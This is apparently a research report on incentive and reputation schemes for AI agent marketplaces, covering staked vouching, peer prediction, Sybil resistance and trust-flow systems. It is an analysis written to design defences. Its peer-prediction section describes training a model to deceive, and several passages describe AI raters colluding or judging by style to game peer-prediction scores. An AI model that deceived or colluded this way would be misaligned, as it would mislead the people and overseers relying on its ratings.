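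The platform also has to estimate *g*, which raters have an incentive to hide. If the rater and the agent secretly have the same owner, *g* is the whole profit from getting the agent hired, which may be far more than any bribe. *d* is zero when nobody can tell whether the work was good, so the next section considers paying raters based on how their reports relate to one another.

### When raters become too cautious

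A penalty for false praise can make raters too harsh. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 U.S. financial reform, made it easier for investors and regulators to take action against credit rating agencies over inaccurate ratings. In practice, an agency is likely to face such action for a high rating on a company that defaults, but not for a low rating on one that survives.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the law. The odds of a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high afterwards, with other factors held constant. The odds of a "false warning", a speculative rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

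The false warnings are weak evidence of error, because a speculative rating isn't a prediction of default within a year. Investors' reactions are stronger evidence. A downgrade lowered a bond's price by 1.02% on average before the law, but by only 0.65% after it. Investors apparently suspected that agencies were now downgrading companies to protect themselves. Upgrades moved prices about as much as before, so good ratings hadn't become noticeably more informative as bad ones became less so.

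The law came just after a severe recession, which could also have affected ratings. Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted for economic conditions and found no similar change around the 2001 recession in the industries where the effect was strongest.

The law also made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in official documents for new securities. Some agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the regulator suspended the rule for those securities.

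AI raters with money at stake, or their owners, could likewise refuse to vouch for any agent without a long record. A platform could discourage this by penalising raters for undue harshness as well as undue praise, but undue harshness is hard to detect when nobody hires the agents they reject. Engineers in Gujarat could measure the pollution at any factory, whereas a platform would have to give some rejected agents test jobs to find out whether they deserved rejection.

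### What people do when referrals affect their pay

Three field experiments tested whether people make better recommendations when their own money depends on the outcome. In *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, Beaman and Magruder (2012) paid 561 men in Kolkata to solve a set of puzzles, then offered each man money to bring a friend or relative who would be good at the same task. Some got a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees. Others got 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50 rupees, depending on how well the person they brought performed.

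Men whose pay depended on the performance of the person they brought were 7 percentage points less likely to bring a relative and 8 points more likely to bring a coworker. The drop for relatives is large, given that fewer than 15% of men brought one. Before the task began, the researchers told these men that they would get the full bonus however well the person did, so the difference must come from whom they chose rather than from coaching or pressure during the task.

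However, only men who had done well on the puzzles themselves brought friends who performed better, and only when their pay depended on how well the friend did. The friends' age, education and other visible characteristics didn't explain why they did better, so these men seem to have known something an employer would have struggled to find out. Men who had done badly couldn't predict how well their friends would do, whatever the pay.

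A stake can therefore make raters use what they know, but a small model that accepts 79% of wrong answers, like the one described earlier, won't judge better because it has money at risk. A stake might still help by discouraging poor judges from vouching at all. In Kolkata, performance pay made the able men more likely than the less able ones to refer anyone.

Performance pay doesn't remove every kind of favouritism. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* reports a recruitment experiment in Malawi in which men were paid according to how well their candidates performed. They still referred few women, even though they could name qualified women when the researchers asked for them.

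Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2012, *You can pick your friends, but you need to watch them*) studied borrowers in South Africa who referred friends to a small lender. A friend might repay because the referrer chose a reliable person (screening) or because the referrer pressed the friend to pay (enforcement). To separate the two effects, the researchers changed the terms after the lender had approved the loan.

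| Bonus promised at the time of referral | Bonus after the loan was approved |
|---|---|
| If the friend repays | Half still had to wait for repayment, and half no longer did |
| If the lender approves the loan | Half got an added bonus for repayment, and half didn't |

Referrers in the two rows had different reasons to choose carefully. Within each row, they chose under the same terms, so any difference in repayment came from what they did afterwards. A repayment bonus of 100 rand (about $12) reduced defaults by 10 percentage points from a base of 20%. *Referrals* (2012), another paper on the experiment, reports no evidence of screening, though its estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

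The lender therefore gained mainly because referrers put pressure on their friends, not because they picked better ones. Similarly, a staked vouch for an AI agent could predict success because the rater supervises the agent and corrects its mistakes. Such a vouch is useful to someone relying on it, but only on jobs where the rater can step in and has a reason to. It wouldn't show that the agent is reliable when it works alone.

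### Bonded vouching among AI agents

Bonded vouching requires a rater to back its recommendation with a stake. ERC-8004 doesn't require this for feedback. Its draft allows validators to put up money that they lose if their checks are wrong, but whoever builds the validation service decides the size of the stake and the rules for taking it. The validation registry was still unused in mid-May 2026.

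*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more complete system for a closed network where every agent has a certified identity. Agents deposit stakes and rate one another after each task. If the system detects a dishonest report, a program on the network's blockchain takes some of the rater's stake, lowers the rater's reputation and can exclude it from later tasks. Honest raters get better reputations and more work.

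The system decides disputes by checking signed records of agents' actions against a set of rules. The rules cover unauthorised tool use, answers that contradict a tool's output, and contradictory messages between agents. They might catch a rater that invents evidence, but a rating that is merely too generous might not break any of them. In the earlier condition, *d* could therefore be high for fabrication and close to zero for leniency.

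The researchers built a prototype and tested it on six kinds of attack. Its detection scores were about 15% higher than those of an existing method that uses a language model as the judge. It recorded 99% of evidence batches in under a third of a second. But they didn't compare ratings with and without stakes, so the tests don't show whether stakes make agents more honest.

### When the agent owns nothing

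People in the referral experiments responded to the bonus because they could keep it. An AI agent may control an account, but the money in it normally belongs to its owner. The agent will try to protect a stake only if its training or instructions lead it to. A stake therefore works mainly by giving the owner a reason to switch to a stricter model, rewrite the agent's instructions or stop it from vouching.

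If the platform collects only after a failure, the owner can avoid most of the loss by keeping the account nearly empty. Suppose a rater owes 50 when an agent it vouched for is exposed, but its account holds only 10. If *d* is 0.1, the expected loss is 1, so a false vouch worth 5 is still profitable. The owner can then abandon the account and open another.

The platform can prevent this by holding the whole stake before it accepts the vouch, but that excludes honest owners with little money. It could instead build up the stake by withholding the rater's earnings. At the payment of 1.25 per vouch in the table, a rater would need 50 vouches to accumulate a single stake of 62.5, so little money would back its early vouches.

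An insurer could also put up the stake and charge the rater a premium. The insurer would then have a reason to assess the rater's judgment. But a fully insured rater loses nothing when it is wrong, unless its premium goes up afterwards. ERC-8004's draft mentions insurance pools as a service that others might build on its records.

An agent with no money could stake its reputation, provided its owner can't sell the agent. ERC-8004 lets an agent's owner transfer its registration to someone else. The owner of a respected rater could therefore have it vouch falsely for other agents, then sell it before they fail, leaving the buyer with the damaged reputation.

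Even a stake that deters lying may not cover the relying party's loss, because the size of the stake depends on what the rater gains from a false vouch, not on the harm the agent does. If an agent deletes a database worth 10,000, a stake of 62.5 pays for less than 1% of the damage. The relying party bears the rest unless it can identify the agent's owner and make them pay. Giving the forfeited stake to the relying party would help a little, but it would also reward false complaints, which a later section discusses.

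## Can raters be paid for honesty when nobody can check the answer?

A stake deters false praise only if somebody eventually finds out that the agent was unreliable. With a research summary or a piece of advice, that may never happen. In such cases, a platform can use peer prediction, which bases each rater's pay on how their report relates to other raters' reports, so the platform doesn't need to know the truth.

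### Paying for predictions instead of agreement

The obvious scheme, paying raters when they agree, can discourage honest criticism, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser showed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004). In their example, half of all products are good and half are bad. Good products give a good experience to 85% of users, and bad ones to 45%. A rater who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next rater will have a good one, so she is more likely to agree with the next rater if she lies.

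Their solution is to turn each report into a forecast of another rater's report. If the first rater says "good", the platform forecasts a 71% chance that the second will also say "good". If the first says "bad", it forecasts a 54% chance of "good". The first rater's score is the logarithm of the probability the platform gave to the second rater's report. A rater who had a bad experience believes the second has a 54% chance of saying "good", so she expects a higher average score from honesty (−0.69) than from lying (−0.75). The platform can add a fixed sum to every score so that nobody loses money.

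To make these forecasts, the platform must know how common good products are and how often each kind pleases its users. It could estimate both from past ratings. Raters must also hold the same beliefs, expect other raters to be honest and care only about the payment. Miller and colleagues suggest raising the payments to outweigh conflicts of interest, but honesty earns only slightly more than lying here. To outweigh a bribe of 5, each point would have to be worth more than 70.

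The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, works even if the platform doesn't know these probabilities. Raters give their own opinion and predict how others will answer. They earn more for accurate predictions and for opinions that are more common than the group predicted. This rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion usually expect more agreement with it than other people do. In the example above, raters with a bad experience expect 46% of others to have had one, while those with a good experience expect 29%. If the product is bad, 55% of raters have a bad experience, but the average prediction is only about 38%, so the raters who answer "bad" earn a bonus.

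Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the Bayesian truth serum with questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, and the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them. The method's main drawback is that it guarantees honesty only with a very large number of raters. A later version works with small groups, which are the usual case in agent registries, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that it pays the most when everyone gives the same answer.

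### Subtracting blind agreement

Raters can also exploit Miller and colleagues' scheme by all giving the same answer. If everyone always says "good", each rater scores −0.34 every time, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which reports don't depend on quality but no rater gains by being the only one to change.

Dasgupta and Ghosh solve this by having raters judge several cases. A rater earns 1 for agreeing with another rater about the same case, and loses 1 if their report on a second case matches the other rater's report on a third. Since the second and third cases are unrelated, those reports should match only by chance. Raters mustn't know in advance which cases the platform will use for the reward and which for the penalty.

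Suppose half of agents are good and each rater is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two honest raters agree about the same agent when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%).

| What both raters do | Agreement on the same agent | Agreement on different agents | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Change half of their "bad" verdicts to "good" | 67% | 62.5% | 0.045 |
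| Always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The rule therefore penalises leniency even when both raters are equally lenient. If only one is lenient, both earn 0.09.

Honesty pays less when most agents are alike. If a share *g* of agents are good and raters are right with probability *a*, honest raters earn

2*g*(1 − *g*)(2*a* − 1)²

When 90% of agents are good, this falls from 0.18 to 0.065, so a marketplace that screens out most bad agents would have to raise its payments to make careful rating worthwhile.

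The rule can fail when there are more than two possible ratings. A rater who thinks an essay deserves 1 out of 5 may expect other raters to say 1 or 2. If they all report 1 for essays they think deserve either grade, they agree more often and can earn more. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other on 104 questions. The condition that makes the rule safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

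An alternative rule, Correlated Agreement, treats two different grades as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. No strategy then earns more than honesty, and ratings that ignore the work earn nothing. But in roughly half of the questions, at least two grades matched exactly the same grades, so raters could use them interchangeably without losing money. If four and five stars were such a pair, raters could give five stars to all four-star and five-star work and earn as much as honest raters. The rule would prevent collapse but could still let ratings bunch at the top of the scale.

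Later rules give stronger guarantees. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes rules under which honesty maximises a rater's expected pay whatever the other raters do. Raters earn more when their reports contain more information about other raters' reports.

### What people did when researchers paid them this way

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested an older rule that compares reports on one case at a time. Players recruited online imagined visiting a house on Halloween and secretly receiving either M&M's or gummy bears. One type of house gave M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Players then reported which sweet they had received, and their pay depended on everyone's reports. They couldn't talk to each other, but they played for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier reports.

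| Pay per round if everyone gives the same answer | Average pay if everyone is honest | Games that settled on one answer | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | $0.91 | 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| $1.50 for either | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| $0.15 for either | $0.50 | under 2% | none |

A fourth payment rule, under which identical answers were no longer an equilibrium, also failed to lead players to honesty in any game. But when other players earned a flat $0.90 a round, two thirds of them told the truth in every round. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) concludes that peer prediction made reports less truthful in this experiment.

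*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) objects that honesty took almost no effort in this game, and that nobody told the players honesty could be an equilibrium. A real platform would want to tell its raters this. Peer prediction may be more useful when honest rating is hard work, because raters on flat pay could then save effort by guessing. Players on flat pay also played alone, so they had no one to copy.

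The multi-task rule removes the incentive that led players to settle on one answer in the first two versions. But players in the third version didn't become honest even though identical answers were unprofitable. People may need to understand why honesty pays, or at least have time to learn that it does. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations in which learners were more likely to remain honest under rules that made honesty the best-paid strategy. AI agents whose owners adjust them to earn more might behave like these learners, but the experiment with people doesn't show whether they would.

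### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to models' answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one. If the estimated probability doubles, the score is about 0.69. The expert only has to predict text, so it needn't be able to answer the question.

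They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To restore its accuracy, they then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers in these pairs, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about 60 times smaller. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy on questions from 85 subjects, and it worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge.

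Peer prediction was also better at detecting deception by models much larger than the one assessing them. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the assessing model. In another test, with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, peer prediction gave larger models higher scores. But it takes more computing time. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter models on about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary judge to assess one.

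These are good results for a method that never sees the right answers. But the models were answering questions, most of which had a definite answer, not rating other agents. In the training experiment, three of the four participants had no instruction to deceive, so a true answer usually matched answers from other participants. The researchers proved their theorems for a participant that deceives on its own, not a group that colludes, and they describe collusion as a challenging problem that needs more research.

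Copies might be able to raise their scores without coordinating on content. Suppose they all open their answers with the same unusual sentence. An expert that had never seen the sentence would probably find the second answer much easier to predict after reading the first, so the copies could earn higher scores without being more truthful. The theory avoids this by assuming that the expert already knows how participants tend to answer.

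### When copies agree about style

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, identify a more general weakness. Students grading each other's essays can see length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. If they all grade by one of these features, their grades agree with each other but still vary from essay to essay, so the multi-task rule treats them as informative. The researchers prove that no rule based only on raters' reports can guarantee that honest, careful rating always pays best, unless the platform knows in advance how honest reports would be distributed. Without that knowledge, the platform can't tell agreement about quality from agreement about something else.

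Suppose half of the agents in the earlier example write long answers, length has nothing to do with quality, and every rater approves only the long ones. Two raters then always agree when they rate the same agent and agree half the time when they rate different agents, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honest raters.

Suppose the platform pairs raters at random, and a share *x* of them judge by length. An honest rater earns nothing when paired with one of these, so honest raters earn 0.18(1 − *x*) on average and the others earn 0.5*x*. Judging by length pays better once *x* exceeds about 26%. One operator running enough copies of a model could reach that share, and so could unrelated owners who happened to choose the same model.

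Even copies that judge quality as well as they can will agree more often than independent raters if they make some of the same mistakes. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time earn 0.34 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, nearly twice what they would earn if their errors were independent. The rule therefore rewards owners for choosing the most popular model, which makes the ratings less informative as a group.

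Pairing raters that run on different models would help if the platform could verify which model each one uses. It wouldn't fully solve the problem, because judges from different companies share some errors and may share a preference for long answers. The platform could also match the second and third cases, which it uses for the penalty, on features such as length. If those two cases are equally long, raters who judge by length will always agree about them and earn 1 − 1 = 0. But this works only for features the platform has thought of, and models may share preferences nobody has noticed.

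### What a few checked cases add

If a trusted evaluator can judge some of the work, a simpler option is to pay raters a flat fee for most cases and, for a random few, pay them according to whether they agree with the evaluator. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, for all the peer-prediction rules they consider, this takes fewer checks than combining peer prediction with checks. A rater's best strategy also doesn't depend on what other raters do. Two of the researchers had helped run a grading system of this kind in a large class for three years, and report that it worked well.

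Suppose careful rating costs 0.03 per case, the evaluator is always right, and a rater earns 1 for matching the evaluator on a checked case. A careful rater matches 80% of the time, and a rater who judges by length matches 50% of the time. With flat pay for unchecked cases, careful rating is worthwhile if the platform checks at least 10% of cases, because the expected gain of 0.1 × 0.3 then equals the cost of 0.03. If the platform uses the multi-task rule for unchecked cases, it must check about 56% before honest raters as a group earn more than raters who all judge by length. The exact shares depend on the size of the payments, but peer prediction generally needs more checks than flat pay because it pays raters to coordinate, and the checks have to outweigh that pay.

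Dasgupta and Ghosh are more optimistic about peer prediction and consider random checks very wasteful at the scale required. They show that under their rule, even a small chance that a trusted rater is on each task makes honest effort essentially the only equilibrium, and the platform doesn't need to know which raters are trusted. But they assume that raters can coordinate only on the quality of the work, which is the assumption most likely to fail with AI raters.

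Checks should therefore come first wherever they are possible, and peer prediction is better suited to work that nobody can check at a reasonable cost. The trusted evaluator must also make different mistakes from the raters. If it were a language model that preferred long answers, the checks would reward raters for preferring them too.

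## Can fake identities and rings of mutual praise be kept out?

Quotas, stakes and peer prediction all work less well if one operator can pose as many raters. The operator can spread its praise over enough accounts to stay under a quota, abandon an account that owes money, or outnumber the honest raters in a peer-prediction scheme. This is a Sybil attack, a term from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002).

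### Why vouching can't fix cheap identities

Douceur considers a computer that deals with strangers over a network and must determine whether two accounts belong to different parties. If no authority certifies identities, the computer can test the accounts itself or let accounts it has already accepted vouch for them.

A test can require each account to do something that one party couldn't easily do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as a hundred members. All the accounts must also take the test at the same moment, or the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and open as many accounts as it likes.

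Relying on accepted accounts to vouch for newcomers has a worse flaw. If a newcomer needs five vouches, an attacker with five accepted accounts can use them to vouch for any number of others. Raising the requirement to 50 makes the attacker work harder once, but every honest newcomer then has to find 50 people to vouch for them.

Douceur concludes that a large open system can't reliably tell fake identities from real ones without a central authority, though that authority may be indirect, such as the bodies that hand out internet addresses. Websites often block automated sign-ups with puzzles that only people can solve, but these don't suit a registry whose members are supposed to be software.

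### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

An agent that cheats can also escape its record by taking a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else.

In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and the threat keeps nearly everyone cooperating. But if new names are free, a cheat can take one and return as a newcomer.

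Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with frequent cheating from established players until they have a record of their own. A player with a good record has little reason to cheat other established players, because starting again under a new identity would mean being treated as a newcomer again. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. They saw the same pattern in real markets such as eBay, where a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods but send them to an established buyer at once.

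The dues take a little over half a unit in total from each player, so they matter most to players who don't stay long. The average gain per round falls from 1 to about 0.95 if players stay for ten rounds on average, and to 0.89 if they stay for five. An agent created for one task would pay the dues and never get the benefits.

A platform could charge an entry fee instead, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would also exclude honest people with little money, as a large stake would.

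### Weighting raters by their own reputation

A ring of accounts that praise each other would gain less if their praise counted for little. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, applies this idea to file-sharing networks where some members passed off corrupted files as genuine.

Each member *i* counts its satisfactory downloads from member *j* and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It sets negative results to zero, then divides each result by their total. The outcome, *c*ᵢⱼ, is the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. Since every member's shares add up to 1, nobody can gain influence by handing out enormous scores. The algorithm then updates all reputations repeatedly until they settle:

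new *t*ᵢ = (1 − *a*)(*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁ + *c*₂ᵢ*t*₂ + … + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ) + *a**p*ᵢ

Here *t*ᵢ is member *i*'s reputation and *n* is the number of members. The *p* values also add up to 1, and are zero for everyone except a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers. The constant *a* sets how much reputation returns to these members in each round.

Without that return, a ring whose members trust only each other would keep all the reputation that reached it and gradually absorb the rest. The table below shows how much reputation a ring ends up with when *a* is 0.1.

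| Situation | Ring's share of all reputation |
|---|---|
| No honest member trusts the ring | 0% |
| Honest members give the ring 1% of their trust | 8% |
| No honest member trusts the ring, but *p* is spread evenly over 100 honest and 1,000 fake accounts | 91% |
| No honest member trusts the ring, but one of five pre-trusted members belongs to it | 20% |

In the first two cases, the ring gains nothing by adding accounts. It can still turn 1% of honest members' trust into 8% of all reputation, because its members keep passing that trust to each other. The last case shows why Kamvar and colleagues warn that no pre-trusted member should belong to a malicious group, and why they suggest choosing very few pre-trusted members.

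In simulations, EigenTrust still reduced bad downloads when 70% of members belonged to a malicious group. But it relies on members who provide good files to judge others honestly too. An AI agent could do excellent work and still overrate agents that run on the same model.

### Why the viewpoint matters

EigenTrust gives a few accounts special treatment, and some such exception is necessary. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation rule can resist Sybil identities. A rule is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves their reputations unchanged (Traupman). Average ratings and upvote counts are both symmetric.

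Symmetric rules fail because an attacker can copy an entire registry, creating one fake account for every real one and making the fakes rate each other in exactly the same pattern. The fake version of the best agent then gets the same score as the real one. At the fees recorded in spring 2026, copying all 122,798 ratings on Base would have cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the accounts.

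The copy is much less convincing to someone who starts from accounts they already trust, because nothing connects those accounts to the fakes. Cheng and Friedman show that rules based on paths or flows through a network of trust can resist Sybils under certain conditions. *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* argues that a member doesn't have to identify every fake account in the network if it can reliably list the honest accounts around it.

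A flow rule treats each link of trust as a pipe with a limited capacity. An account's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the member requesting the score. Suppose a company trusts two suppliers' agents for 10 units each. One agent trusts an account in an attacker's cluster for 3 units, and the other trusts an account there for 2. The cluster contains a thousand fake accounts that claim to trust each other for a million units each. The company's score for any of them is still at most 5, because every route into the cluster runs through one of those two links.

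However, limiting each account doesn't automatically limit the cluster. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that under a simple flow rule, fake accounts' scores can add up to any amount even though each one is limited. If the company treated each score as a separate spending limit, it could lose 5 units to each of the thousand accounts, or 5,000 in total. To make the accounts share the 5 units, the system must reduce the remaining trust as the company spends, so that after it pays 2 units to one fake account, only 3 are left for the other 999.

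### Anduin: using payments as links

Flow rules require data on who trusts whom, and few agents have enough ratings to provide it. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that uses payments instead. The researchers collected 66.1 million payments made through x402 between 23 March and 26 August 2026, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The payments totalled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most of these payments.

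Anduin rates an unfamiliar provider for a buyer by finding co-users, who are other buyers that use at least one of the buyer's providers, and checking how much they have paid the unfamiliar one. Ramji and colleagues propose three ways to turn these payments into a score. Suppose a buyer has paid a familiar provider $4. One co-user has paid $8 each to that provider and the unfamiliar one, and another has paid $1 to each.

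| Rule | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | The co-users share the buyer's $4 of capacity | 4 |
| Sum | Each co-user gets a separate $4 of capacity, and the rule adds their contributions | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Amplified flow | The two co-users pool $8 of capacity, so the larger spender can use more than $4 | 8 |

When fake buyers pay an attacker's provider, the attacker gets the money back and loses only the transaction fees. But to count as co-users, the fake buyers must also pay a provider that the real buyer uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three rules, a score built on fake buyers can't exceed what the attacker has paid to providers the real buyer uses, however many fakes it creates.

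Ramji and colleagues tested the rules on 813 buyers who paid an established provider for the first time in the 30 days after 21 June 2026. The rules used only the previous 90 days of payments to rank an average of 381 possible providers for each buyer. They checked how often each rule ranked the buyer's actual choice first, then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to promote a new provider to all 813 buyers.

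| Ranking rule | Ranked the actual choice first | Cost of first place | Cost of reaching the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Amount co-users spent | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Collaborative filtering is the usual way to recommend what similar customers bought. Amplified flow was almost as accurate as collaborative filtering and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. The simple flow rule was much less accurate, mainly because it tied several providers for the top score for 78% of buyers.

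The $8,259 is about 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in total during the 90 days. Whether it would deter an attacker depends on how much those buyers would then spend on the attacker's service. An attacker could also target only some buyers. Reaching first place for the biggest buyer, who spent $12,612, would cost $291, or 2.3% of that amount.

The attacker's real cost may be even lower. The calculation treats money paid to honest providers as lost, but the attacker gets their services in return and might have a use for them. More seriously, the proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. An attacker could first sell the buyer a cheap, useful service, then have its fake buyers pay for the same service. The attacker would get that money back and lose only the fees.

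The accuracy figures also measure whether Anduin predicted a buyer's choice, not whether the choice was good. Just over half of the buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them, which could mean the buyer was disappointed or needed the service only once. Counting the different days on which a buyer paid a provider raised amplified flow's accuracy to 25.5%, perhaps because returning on another day is better evidence of satisfaction.

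### AgentValve: using up trust with each payment

Anduin ranks providers but doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose to them. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) propose *AgentValve* for open markets, which limits this loss by making fake accounts share the trust that honest members extend to them.

A buyer's agent can pay a seller only if enough unused trust connects them. If the agent trusts B for 10 units and B trusts the seller for 8, the agent can pay the seller up to 8 units through B. If it pays 5, a program on the blockchain reserves 5 units on both links, so nobody else can use those units in the meantime. The agent's feedback then determines what happens to the reserved trust.

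| Buyer's feedback | Reserved trust | New trust |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | Buyer now trusts the seller directly for 5 more units |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes available again | None |
| Negative | Disappears from both links | None |

To get started, a new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust from one of a few accounts that everyone assumes to be honest. An attacker therefore has to pay 10 units for the chance to steal 10, but honest sellers have to pay the fee too.

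Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions from January to August 2026. They added up to 10,000 fake accounts behind several groups of real ones. The fakes didn't change how much honest buyers could lose at any one time. Under two other rules, which counted positive feedback or transaction value across the whole market, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The result mostly confirms that the software works as intended, because the limit on losses follows from the mathematics.

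The tests of ordinary use are better evidence of whether the system is practical. The Ethereum network had 1,055 accounts and only 1,628 links. Of 100 attempted payments, 44 were impossible by any route because there was too little trust between the two accounts. With the most permissive settings shown, AgentValve allowed 50 of the 100. In an artificial network with six links per account, the same settings allowed every payment. AgentValve would therefore suit a mature market better than a young one, where buyers know few sellers and need the most help finding trustworthy ones.

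The simplest payments cost between $0.04 and $0.21 to process at Ethereum's prices. The median payment in Anduin's data is only one cent, so AgentValve would need a cheaper blockchain or larger payments.

A malicious buyer can also use false complaints to destroy trust between honest members, but it must first pay honest sellers to connect to them. In the Ethereum network, well-connected attackers destroyed an average of up to 3.6 units of trust for every unit they paid.

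### Tying agents to a person or firm

Another option is to certify who is behind each account. Ford and Strauss argue that online misbehaviour usually happens because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person events where each person can get one online identity.

Friedman and Resnick use an analogy with carbon paper to describe how such identities can be issued privately. An applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with a carbon sheet. The issuer checks the applicant's real identity, confirms that they haven't applied before, and signs the outside of the envelope. The signature goes through to the paper inside. The applicant can then prove that the issuer approved the pseudonym, but the issuer never learns what it is. Encryption can do the same online.

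An agent registry could use this system without limiting how many agents each person runs. All of an owner's agents would carry the same certificate, so the registry could count their ratings as one opinion. Quotas on top marks would also be easier to enforce, since an owner couldn't get around them by opening more accounts.

Privacy and accountability still conflict. A certificate that hides the owner's name can stop someone from returning after a ban, but it doesn't help a customer find out whom to sue after an agent deletes their database. The issuer could keep the name and reveal it after a serious complaint, but owners would then have to trust the issuer with a record of what their agents do. Using one pseudonym across every marketplace also stops a cheat from starting again elsewhere, but it lets anyone connect all of an honest owner's activities.

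Certification can also exclude people who lack the required documents or can't attend an event. A single company, meanwhile, can get several certificates by setting up subsidiaries. People could also lend or sell their identities, although Friedman and Resnick expect most to be reluctant. It isn't clear who would issue certificates for the open internet, where agents have no central authority. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

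### Good newcomers and generous customers

Systems that rely on existing connections make it harder for good newcomers to compete. Anduin can't rate a provider until one of the buyer's co-users has paid it, and in the test it considered only the 3,649 providers that at least two buyers had paid in the previous 90 days. If buyers follow its rankings, a better provider that arrives later may struggle to get its first customers. Anduin also can't rate any provider for a buyer who has never bought anything. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of vetted providers, but that would give the people who compile the list much of the influence that an open market was meant to spread.

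None of these systems stops real customers from giving overly generous ratings, as employers on the freelance marketplace did, and in AgentValve such generosity increases the amount at risk. Suppose a buyer can pay a bad seller up to 5 units through another agent. It pays 5, receives poor work and gives positive feedback anyway. The 5 units become available again and the buyer gains a direct link worth another 5, so it can now pay the seller 10. If it keeps paying the maximum and praising the results, the limit rises to 20 and then 40. The limit still holds against fake accounts, but honest buyers have raised it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they limit only the possible loss at any one moment, not the total over time, and that a seller can repeat a fraud if buyers don't notice it before the deadline.

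## Can records of what happened replace opinions?

Keeping fake accounts out doesn't stop genuine customers from praising poor work. A platform can partly avoid this problem by looking at what customers did as well as what they wrote. The eBay measure described earlier does this by lowering a seller's score when buyers leave no rating. Tadelis and his co-author Nosko found that almost two million sellers averaged 64% on this measure and 99.3% on eBay's usual one, which compares only positive and negative ratings.

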